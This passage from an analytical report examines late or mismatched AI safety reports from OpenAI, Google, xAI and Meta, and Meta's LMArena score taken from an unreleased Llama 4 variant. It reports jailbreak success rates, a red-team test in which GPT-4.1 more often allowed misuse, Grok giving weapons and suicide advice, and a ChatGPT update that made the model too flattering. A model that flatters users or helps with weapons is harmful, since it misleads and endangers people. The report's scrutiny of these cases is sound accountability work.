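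On 28 April, when people had been using the model for more than a month, Google replaced the card with the 17-page version. TIME reported that the new card described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counted eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside evaluations, the information critics had originally asked for.

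Google executive Tulsee Doshi defended the missing model card to TechCrunch by calling the release "experimental", according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) noted that Google still intended to publish a card later.

This defence has some merit, but it is weak in Google's case. Developers do change experimental models quickly, so a detailed report may soon describe a version that nobody uses. A small trial also exposes fewer people to the model's faults. But Google's cards carry a notice that the company may update them "from time-to-time", as in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), so it could have published a provisional card in March and revised it. The trial wasn't small either, because by mid-April people could use the model through two of Google's websites,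 with some limits, and Google was offering it widely to American college students.

A model can also stay experimental permanently. Google never released Gemini 2.0 Pro as anything else, and its list of model cards has no card for that model, only a footnote explaining that it was experimental. If companies don't have to report on experimental models, they can offer one to the public indefinitely without publishing anything about its safety. Experimental status might justify a shorter report, but the company should still publish one.

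Google's other defence was that a fuller report would follow. It promised a technical report "once per model family", after general release. It kept that promise with *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which came out in late June, about three months after the first public access. Bankston worried that "once per model family" might mean no separate results for specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the model they come from. Google's list does include separate cards for some specialised versions, including Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

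A promise of a later report is more useful if it comes with a date and an interim version. The EU's code of practice allows an extension only if there is an interim version. Google provided neither a date nor an interim card in March 2025, and OpenAI gave no date for GPT‑4o's card. If the fuller report waits for general release, it may also describe a newer version of the model than the one people used in the meantime.

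### Did Google break its promises?

Google told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, 60 British parliamentarians called the late card "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

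Google has a fairly good case that its lateness didn't break the wording of its commitments, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. Even PauseAI accuses it only of violating "the spirit" of the Seoul commitment on assessing risk. PauseAI's stronger charge is about the Seoul promise on outside testing, because Google had not answered when reporters asked whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Only around the time of the letter, when the model had been public for five months, did Google tell TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research and the security firm Dreadnode.

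The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the exact dates of their tests. Defining deployment this way would have ended the argument about experimental releases. California has since adopted much the same definition in SB 53.

### GPT‑4.1 and the "not frontier" defence

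OpenAI launched GPT‑4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no plan to publish a system card for it. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better than GPT‑4.1 on many benchmarks.

For its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI about the missing report, and a spokesperson pointed to two documents. The new Preparedness Framework focuses on deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. A 2023 post limited OpenAI's commitments to models more powerful than the industry frontier. On this wording, OpenAI probably did not break its promises. Steven Adler, the former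 OpenAI researcher, thought people could reasonably disagree about whether to test fine-tuned models (existing models that a company has trained further), but he wanted OpenAI to say more clearly that it had dropped an earlier commitment to test them.

OpenAI's findings about stronger models also suggest that GPT‑4.1 was unlikely to pose severe risks. Two days after its launch, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, this time with a system card, in which it concluded that neither model reached the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. GPT‑4.1 was weaker than these models, so it probably stayed below High too.

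But nobody outside OpenAI could make this argument on 14 April, because OpenAI hadn't yet published o3's system card. The argument also relies on the assumption that a model that is weaker overall is weaker at everything that matters. GPT‑4.1 was particularly good at programming, and OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT‑4o, which had reached Medium for persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same week. Kahn and Nolan wrote that, without a report, nobody could know whether GPT‑4.1 passed thresholds that GPT‑4o had stayed below.

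The argument is weaker still for ordinary failures. SplxAI, a company that sells red teaming, built a financial-advice chatbot with eleven security rules and ran over 1,000 simulated cases on it. With the instructions SplxAI had written for GPT‑4o, the GPT‑4.1 version was three times as likely as the GPT‑4o version to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended prompts to those instructions didn't help. A new set written from scratch did better, but SplxAI's staff needed four to five hours to get it right. The firm has an interest in finding problems, and it tested only one invented chatbot, so the factor of three is not a general measure. Still, the test shows that a business could lose some of its protection by switching to GPT‑4.1, which it could not have inferred from knowing that o3 was more powerful.

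Whether a model is "frontier" depends on how it compares with the best models in existence, but most customers compare a new model with the one they already use. SplxAI researcher Dominik Jurinčić expected many businesses to move from GPT‑4o to GPT‑4.1 because OpenAI presented it as a kind of successor. OpenAI later added GPT‑4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave free users the smaller GPT‑4.1 mini. A few pages on how GPT‑4.1 differed from GPT‑4o would have answered most of these objections. OpenAI may have been right that the model did not need the full set of tests for severe risks, but that is a weak reason to publish nothing.

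### Grok 4 and tests without results

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and it had published none for earlier versions either. The company did not answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

Two of the sharpest critics worked for competitors. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He conceded that OpenAI's and Google's reporting had problems, but said they at least did some safety assessment before a launch and documented what they found. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that there was no information about safety tests and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He added that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and methods of suicide. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* also mentions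 an anonymous researcher whose own tests found "no meaningful safety guardrails". Barak and Marks had an interest in making a rival look bad, and Barak raised this conflict himself. But anyone could see that there was no card, and people with access to Grok could try the requests he described.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. If he was right, xAI did not launch the model untested, which would have been worse than not publishing the results. But having results would also make the failure to publish harder to excuse, because a company that already has its scores can publish a table of them in a day. His reply did not answer Marks's questions about which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called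 for more safeguards.

xAI published a card for Grok 4 on or about 20 August, at least 34 days after the launch. Some of the results would have been useful in July. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company compares the newer model with Grok 4, which scored 55% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The human baseline was 22%. A good score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon, but it does make the strength of the safeguards an urgent question. Users in July had neither the score nor a description of the safeguards.

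### What readers lose in the first weeks

People make many of their decisions about a model soon after its release, when companies choose whether to build it into their products, journalists review it, and universities and public bodies decide whether to allow it. A report published in the second month can still change these decisions, but by then reversing them takes time and money. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or a plane if its makers planned to bring it to market first and look into safety afterwards.

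When a safety report is late or missing, outside researchers also can't compare their findings with the developer's. Soon after Grok 4 launched, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question. xAI had not published a model card at launch, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested for this behaviour and missed it, known about it and accepted it, or never tested for it.

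A company that publishes its safety report late already knows how the launch went. It has seen the complaints, may have fixed some of the faults, and can choose what to emphasise accordingly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Google rewrote results in this way, but a company that publishes on launch day commits to its judgement before the public can test it. Readers of a late report also may not be able to tell whether a given test influenced the decision to launch, unless the company dates its tests.

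A report published on time can still be poor. Meta published its model card for Llama 4 within days of the launch in April 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found that it had about one page on severe risks, with no figures.

### Launches in 2026

Meta's safety report for its next important model, Muse Spark, was long but late. Meta launched the model on 8 April 2026 and said that day that it had gone through extensive safety evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Meta also promised a new series of reports that would explain its deployment decisions and admit where its evaluations fell short. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, has more than 150 pages and a cover date of 28 April, 20 days after the launch.

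The report contained information that would have been useful earlier. Meta judged that without safeguards the model probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, so its decision to launch depended on safeguards that outsiders could not examine in detail until the report came out. Meta also reported that the model was weak against attackers who adapt their approach over several turns of a conversation. These attackers succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

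California's SB 53 was already in force, but the 20-day gap alone doesn't show whether Meta missed the law's launch-day deadline. The law applies only if Meta used enough computing power to train the model. Meta claimed that it could match its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, but that doesn't reveal the total. Meta may also have met the law's requirements by posting a shorter document by 8 April.

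Muse Spark also has a Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. Meta began to roll it out gradually with the April release, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence*. Meta later published a separate *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which concluded that the mode stayed in the same risk categories as the basic model. systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, a reference page that is not the best authority for a date, dates the report to 3 June. If that is right, the first users had the mode for up to 56 days before the report was published. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and had a report of more than 100 pages online the same day.

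Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify because Google released it in stages. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind programme, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Google said it was still collecting feedback from early testers and improving the safeguards. On 13 October it published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and its list of model cards has the same date for Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so the first defenders had the model before this edition of the report existed. The delay was at most 13 days from their first access.

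Google's reasoning resembles its "experimental" defence of 2025 but is much more convincing here, because the company really did restrict the model to a vetted group of defenders while it worked on the safeguards. Those defenders were still outside users who had to rely on what Google told them. The public eventually got a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report. In his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the length but complained that many scores weren't explained well enough to show what they meant.

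The table lists the launches for which at least one of the dates is known. "Up to" and "at least" mark delays for which the evidence gives only a maximum or a minimum.

| Model | First outside use | First safety report | Days between | Length | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | Long web page | Card "forthcoming" |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Not established | Not established | Not established |
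| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | About 21 | 6 pages, later 17 | "Experimental"; fuller report to follow |
| GPT‑4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No report | None | "Not a frontier model" |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 | About 31 pages | None needed |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025, by the 17th | About 20 August 2025 | At least 34 | Not established | None from xAI; an adviser said it had run tests |
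| GPT‑5.3‑Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | Not established | None needed |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 (date on card) | Not established | 8 pages | Not established |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 (cover date) | 20 | Over 150 pages | Tested before launch; report promised |
| Muse Spark Contemplating (Meta) | From April 2026, gradually | 3 June 2026 | Up to 56 | Not established | Not established |
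| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 | Over 100 pages | None needed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 | Not established | None needed |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026, cyber defenders only | By 13 October 2026 | Up to 13 | 14 and 217 pages | Limited access while improving safeguards |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.7 (xAI) | 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

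Delays at OpenAI, Google and Meta seem to have become shorter. The main models these companies launched in 2026 had a safety report within three weeks of launch, and several had one on the same day. Muse Spark's Contemplating mode may be an exception. This is a small selection of launches, though, and leaves out many minor models.

SB 53 may explain part of the improvement, since a large developer can now be fined for publishing late, but it can't be the only cause. Google published its card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it launched the model and before the law took effect. Meta's 20-day gap came three months after the law took effect. The criticism in 2025 may also have helped.

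There is too little evidence to show a trend for xAI. Its disclosure has improved, from no card for Grok 3 to an eight-page card for Grok 4.20 with scores for hacking, biology, deception and manipulation. But xAI writes in that card that Grok 4.20 "is publicly available" through its apps, so users may well have had the model before the card was published. To measure any delay, a reader would need the date xAI first offered Grok 4.20 to the public and an archived copy showing when the card went online.

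## Whether the tested version is the released version

A safety report published on launch day may contain results for an earlier version of the model. Developers start testing before they finish training because red teaming and outside studies take time to arrange, so some mismatch between the tested and released versions is normal. Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the developer changed after testing and how close the results were to a limit.

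### What can change after a test

Further post-training can change a test score substantially. In OpenAI's voice-identification test of GPT‑4o, the failure rate fell from 17% for the early version to 2% for the deployed one. But training can also make behaviour worse, as the update that made ChatGPT too flattering did, or make a model more capable, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions more closely.

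Tools matter too, because a model that can run programs can finish tasks it could otherwise only describe. If a model often writes its commands in a format the test software can't read, it will fail a hacking task even if it has the skills to complete it. A later version without this fault may do much better.

A company can also offer the same model with more computing time per answer. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 before its launch. In the American tests, extra attempts raised the share of tasks o1 solved on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, from 35% in an average single attempt to 45% with ten attempts at each task.

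If a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a task one time in ten therefore has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If all the Cybench tasks had been equally hard for o1, its 35% would have risen to almost 99%. It rose only to 45% because o1 solved some tasks on most attempts and failed more than half of them every time. Extra computing therefore helps most with tasks that a model solves only occasionally. It also helps more if someone can recognise a correct answer. A hacking competition provides a secret string that proves success, but a model choosing among its own answers to an open question may choose a wrong one.

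Finally, testers may get a version without all the safeguards of the released product. This version will usually look more dangerous than the product, while a checkpoint that is bad at using tools will look less dangerous. If a checkpoint has both faults, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether they overstate or understate the product's danger.

### Finding the version behind a result

The first step is to find the version named beside each result, because one report can combine results from several versions. The product's name alone is weak evidence, since companies often use it for every checkpoint. US AISI and UK AISI explain in their report that they tested an early version of o1 without all the safeguards planned for the public release, but on the next page they describe the subject as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". A reader who saw only that description would think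 that they had tested the finished product.

The next thing to check is whether the developer states what changed after the test. In the system card for GPT‑4.5, OpenAI (2025) warns that production scores "may vary slightly" because of system updates, final parameters and other factors. The warning is too general for readers to judge the size of any difference. It would be more useful if the company said what it had and hadn't changed, for example that it had added a week of training on refusals but kept the same tools.

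The last step is to ask which tests the company repeated on the final version. A company can easily rerun automated tests, but it has to organise human red teaming again and give outside testers new access. The phrase "we tested the final model" may therefore be true only of the automated tests. The same three steps apply to benchmark scores. Some of the scores for Meta's Llama 4, for example, came from a version that ordinary users did not get.

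### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 with a system card on 5 December 2024. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, noticed that o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks, and asked what OpenAI had done to the model. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of these benchmarks on the release version, and that it had run the preparedness evaluations, its tests for severe risks, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

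Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* collected these exchanges and argued that the card OpenAI published for o1 described a substantially weaker model than the one it released. Before he learned of the mismatch, he had drafted a review in which he refused to believe several scores because they showed almost no progress over o1-preview. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card applied to the released o1 and to o1 pro, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

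When asked why OpenAI had not tested the current version and revised the card, Roon said that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. He added that the preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. That is a reasonable account of their purpose, but it makes the mismatch more serious, because an outdated score may hide a capability that the test was supposed to find, rather than just undersell the product.

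OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN threats, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. If the released model was more capable than the tested one, these ratings could have been too low. Zvi thought o1 might belong at Medium in more categories, but he would have been surprised if it had reached High, the level at which OpenAI's rules would have stopped the launch. So the mismatch probably did not lead OpenAI to release a model it should have held back. Zvi worried mainly that the same mistakes could cause OpenAI to misclassify a later, more dangerous model.

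In his title, Zvi claimed somewhat more than his evidence showed. Roon's statements covered the preparedness evaluations and some other benchmarks, including one for machine-learning engineering. Zvi inferred that the tests of refusals and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) were also run on the earlier checkpoint, but elsewhere in the review he wrote that he was unsure which o1 OpenAI had tested. He also wrongly presumed that METR had tested the final model, because its results looked much stronger than OpenAI's. METR replied that it had tested an earlier checkpoint, not the released o1 or o1 pro, and that OpenAI had disclosed this in the system card.

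METR's correction supports OpenAI on disclosure, because at least this part of the card identified the version. It also shows that a weaker checkpoint doesn't fully explain OpenAI's low scores. With agent software tailored to the model, METR's checkpoint performed about as well as humans who had two hours for each task. But METR attributed about 70% of the failures it saw to likely spurious causes, such as misusing the tools provided, and did not consider the result a good upper limit on the model's abilities. In its experience with earlier models, about half of such failures could be fixed with little effort. This gives some support to Zvi's other complaint, that OpenAI had not tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

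The two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, also found faults in how their early version of o1 called tools and formatted its output. They changed their prompts, added ways for the model to recover from errors, and reran the full set of tests. In the UK AISI tests, o1 solved 79% of the cyber tasks at the "technical non-expert" level, compared with 90% for the best existing model, although it matched that model on the harder "apprentice" tasks. Formatting faults may have contributed to the low score on the easier tasks. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests, and that their report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1".

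OpenAI, METR and the two institutes all tested some version of o1 before the launch, but the evidence about severe risks came largely from versions other than the released one. The institutes stated this limitation on the first page of their report. For OpenAI's own preparedness evaluations, readers learned of it from social media posts by Roon, an employee who was himself "not entirely sure" why the company had not communicated it better.

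### GPT‑4.5 and "nearly identical" checkpoints

OpenAI described its testing more clearly when it released GPT‑4.5 on 27 February 2025. It ran automated preparedness evaluations during training and on early post-trained checkpoints, followed by "a final automated eval sweep on the launched model". The o1 tests seem to have lacked this last step. The final sweep covered only the automated tests, though. OpenAI did not use direct human red teaming for GPT‑4.5, and relied instead on difficult prompts from the red teaming of earlier models, which it could run automatically.

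METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT‑4.5 a week before the release. It also received some of OpenAI's internal results and compared them with its own. In both sets of results, GPT‑4.5 fell between GPT‑4o and o1. METR's agent software was designed for o1, so a set-up made for GPT‑4.5 might have produced a higher score.

METR thought GPT‑4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but mainly because of its general understanding of current models, according to a post copied in Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*. It did not think its tests, or the results OpenAI had shared, were enough to rule out all large-scale risks. The outside evidence concerned the earlier checkpoint, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's own final sweep to connect it with the released product. For GPT‑4.5 this is a fairly small assumption, since OpenAI's tests also found it weaker than o1 on most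 of the preparedness evaluations.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on safety tests of checkpoints that OpenAI was still developing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The report was mostly about how little time testers now had, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

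OpenAI may well have been right about many of its models, but "nearly identical" is a claim about measurements, which a company can support by publishing scores for both versions. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Roon's account of o1, in which the released model followed instructions noticeably better than the tested one. Two checkpoints can be similar in most respects and still differ in an ability that determines the result of a particular test.

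Testing early checkpoints also has advantages, because outsiders get more time and the company can still act on what they find. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT‑4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that outside assessors of o3, released in April 2025, received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that Microsoft's red team tested several checkpoints of GPT‑5's reasoning model. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it isn't a fully independent tester. Testers with access to a series of versions can see whether a problem is growing or disappearing, but they may not have repeated every test on the last one.

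### GPT‑5.4 Pro

The dispute about GPT‑5.4 Pro concerns computing time. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT‑5.4 Thinking, its new reasoning model, and GPT‑5.4 Pro, a more powerful and much more expensive variant. Pro was available to programmers through the API and to customers on the Pro and Enterprise plans, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. OpenAI introduced the accompanying safety document, *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), as a card for the Thinking model.

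*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), a post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, argued against this. OpenAI's published benchmark results suggested that Pro was the best system in the world at several kinds of work. The writers expected it also to lead on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but they found no public safety results for it. They considered catastrophic harm from Pro "highly unlikely", largely because OpenAI's usual safeguards, such as its classifiers for weapons-related requests, also protected Pro. They still thought the release set a bad precedent and gave researchers a false picture of the risks.

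They had noticed the problem during another project, after mistakenly spending $6,000 to run LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, on GPT‑5.2 Pro instead of GPT‑5.2 Thinking. Pro scored 78.3% without tools on the questions about scientific figures, comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for OpenAI's own results for comparison, they found that GPT‑5.2 Pro had no system card either. The result suggests that scores for the Thinking version may understate what Pro can do, though one benchmark can't establish that Pro was more dangerous.

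Readers of the post objected that Pro was probably not a separate model. They thought it used the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with added software that produced several lines of reasoning and selected the best. One of them understood OpenAI's position to be that a model safe to release remains safe inside such software, because tests of the model should already allow for what a malicious user might build around it. An outsider could partly imitate Pro by asking the Thinking model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer.

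Mahajan and the co-author accepted much of this. They added a correction describing Pro as probably "fancy scaffolding" and acknowledging that others had raised the issue since at least o3-pro in 2025. They kept their recommendations because the best complete system "has meaningfully greater capabilities" in areas relevant to catastrophic risk than the model alone. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a similar point about o3-pro. He said the document is called a system card because the model isn't the only thing that matters, and that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment wasn't worth repeating, it should say so.

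OpenAI does not seem to have answered the post directly, but it has explained its approach in other cards. The GPT‑5 card defines Pro as the Thinking model with "parallel test time compute", which means that it works on several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI called the Thinking model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology because the Thinking model was near the High threshold there and extra computing could raise the score. In the card for GPT‑5.5, which came out the month after the model discussed in the post, OpenAI (2026) again used the main model's results as proxies. It evaluated Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

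This is a sensible rule for saving effort, and it answers part of the criticism. A model's behavior, such as how it responds to a plainly harmful request, probably carries over to a version with the same weights. Its capabilities carry over less well, since customers pay for Pro because it can do more. For cybersecurity, the gap may have mattered less with GPT‑5.4, because OpenAI had already given the Thinking model the safeguards it requires at High. Pro would have needed stricter ones only if it had reached Critical. Nobody outside the company could check the reasoning for biology. OpenAI could have met most of the criticism with a paragraph confirming that Pro used the same weights, listing the tests it had repeated and explaining why the others weren't necessary.

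California's SB 53 was already in force, but it probably didn't require a separate report for Pro, because a setting that only adds computation per answer involves no new training. A critic who thinks the law did require one would have to argue that Pro was a "substantially modified version" of the Thinking model.

### When an earlier test is enough

A result from an earlier version can still support a launch if the company describes the later changes and they were small compared with the gap between the model's score and the threshold. Suppose a model scores S on a dangerous-capability test, the threshold is T, and the later changes could raise the score by at most D. The earlier result is enough if S + D is below T. If the threshold is 70, a model that scores 20 has room for a good deal of further training, while one that scores 65 may need a new test after a minor update. OpenAI's decision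 to test GPT‑5 Pro separately for biology follows this logic. In practice, D is an estimate and the threshold is often a matter of committee judgement, so an outsider usually can't make this calculation. The company can help by reporting how far scores moved between earlier checkpoints.

Repeating the key tests is more reliable, because it replaces the estimate of D with a measurement. The company can repeat only the tests that came closest to a threshold and those for abilities that the later training was meant to improve. If these scores have barely changed, the longer studies by outsiders probably still apply. If they have changed a lot, the company should repeat the longer studies too, or at least tell readers that those studies describe a weaker model. GPT‑4.5's final sweep was a good example of the shorter round of tests.

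Testing an earlier version can be more informative than testing the finished product if the earlier version was more dangerous. The research-only GPT‑4o, which answered biology questions without refusing, was meant for this kind of test. If that version can't help much with a weapon, the released model, with the same knowledge and more safeguards, shouldn't be able to either. This argument holds only if the tested version was at least as capable as the released one. The o1 that the two governments tested had fewer safeguards than the product, but it also had faults in using tools, so its low scores don't support the same conclusion about the final model.

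Companies do not always produce such a version for each new model. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had promised to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse but had done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's report on o3-mini, for example, gave a result of this kind for GPT‑4o but none for a newer model. OpenAI replied that no agreed standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. But a result from an older model can't serve as an upper limit for a newer, more capable one, because the older model may lack knowledge that the new one has.

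## Benchmark scores from a version users did not get: Llama 4

An unrepresentative version can also make a product look better than it is. The best-known example is Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025. The disputed score measured how much people liked the model's answers, so it was a capability score and not a safety test. But the case is unusually easy to check because Meta let anyone download the released model, so outsiders could compare it with the version behind the score.

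### The score of 1417

Meta launched two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT‑4o.

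A careful reader could have worked out from "experimental chat version" that there was more than one Maverick, but Meta used the score as evidence of what Maverick offered, without saying in that sentence that the experimental version was unavailable. On LMArena the model was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". That name was accurate, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, but voters weren't told that the results didn't apply to the model people could download. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who had been impressed by the model's second-place ranking, told The Verge in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) that he was kicking himself for "not reading the small print".

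Many users remarked that Llama 4 answered quite differently on LMArena than it did through other services, even when they used the standing instructions that Meta recommended. *Llama 4*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, used the wording of the announcement to explain that the LMArena version was "just a different model". TechCrunch was the first to report that Meta's materials described that version as "optimized for conversationality".

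On 8 April LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy was not what it expected from model providers, and promised to test the downloadable version and revise its rules.

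The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in the comparisons, the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. This version fell from second place to fifth under LMArena's style control setting, which adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting. LMArena also tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, behind older models including GPT‑4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

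The lower rank isn't a reliable measure of the released model's abilities either. The Decoder noted that many models had very close scores, and that an older model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks, the released model ranked 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release. Small choices in scoring can also change results. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's overall score from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

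### How votes become ratings

LMArena rates AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each one a single number for its strength. Ranking them by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. The method finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of matchups with other models links them. LMArena originally used the Elo system from chess, and people still call the ratings "Elo scores".

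If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate against that model, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 50 points corresponds to a win rate of about 57%, 100 points to 64%, and 200 points to 76%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1417 is uninformative without other models' ratings.

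For the two Mavericks, d is 1417 minus the released version's rating, which can't be determined from its rank of 32nd. If that rating were 1317, the formula implies that voters should prefer the experimental version in 64% of direct comparisons. At 1267, the figure would be 70%. A 150-point gap is a large advantage in a crowded ranking, but it wouldn't mean the released version was useless, since it would still win three in ten comparisons.

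The rating of 1307 with style control is also for the experimental version, only calculated differently, so it can't be used as the released version's rating. The 110-point difference from the unadjusted rating of 1417 doesn't translate into a win rate. The experimental version still ranked fifth after the adjustment, which suggests that it had advantages beyond the length and formatting of its answers. Voters may have liked its tone, or it may have given better answers to the kinds of questions people ask on LMArena.

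### Choosing among private variants

Companies can also test unreleased models on LMArena under code names. In April 2024 an unknown "gpt2-chatbot" puzzled users and turned out to belong to OpenAI, as Willison recorded in *12 posts tagged "lm-arena"*. Private testing has a legitimate purpose, which is to help a company choose among the several good candidates it often has near the end of development by finding out which one people prefer. But if the company tests many candidates and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be too high.

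Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants. Each rating is based on a limited number of votes, so by chance some ratings will be too high and others too low. The standard error measures the typical size of these errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, even though the company has not improved the model.

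To convert this into points, suppose a model wins about half its votes against opponents with well-established ratings. After n votes, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347/√n points. With 2,000 votes, that is about 8 points, so the best of 27 equal variants would score about 16 points too high. A model with a true 16-point lead over its opponent would win about 52% of the time. If the variants differ in quality, picking the top one also selects for real improvement, but its score will still tend to include some luck.

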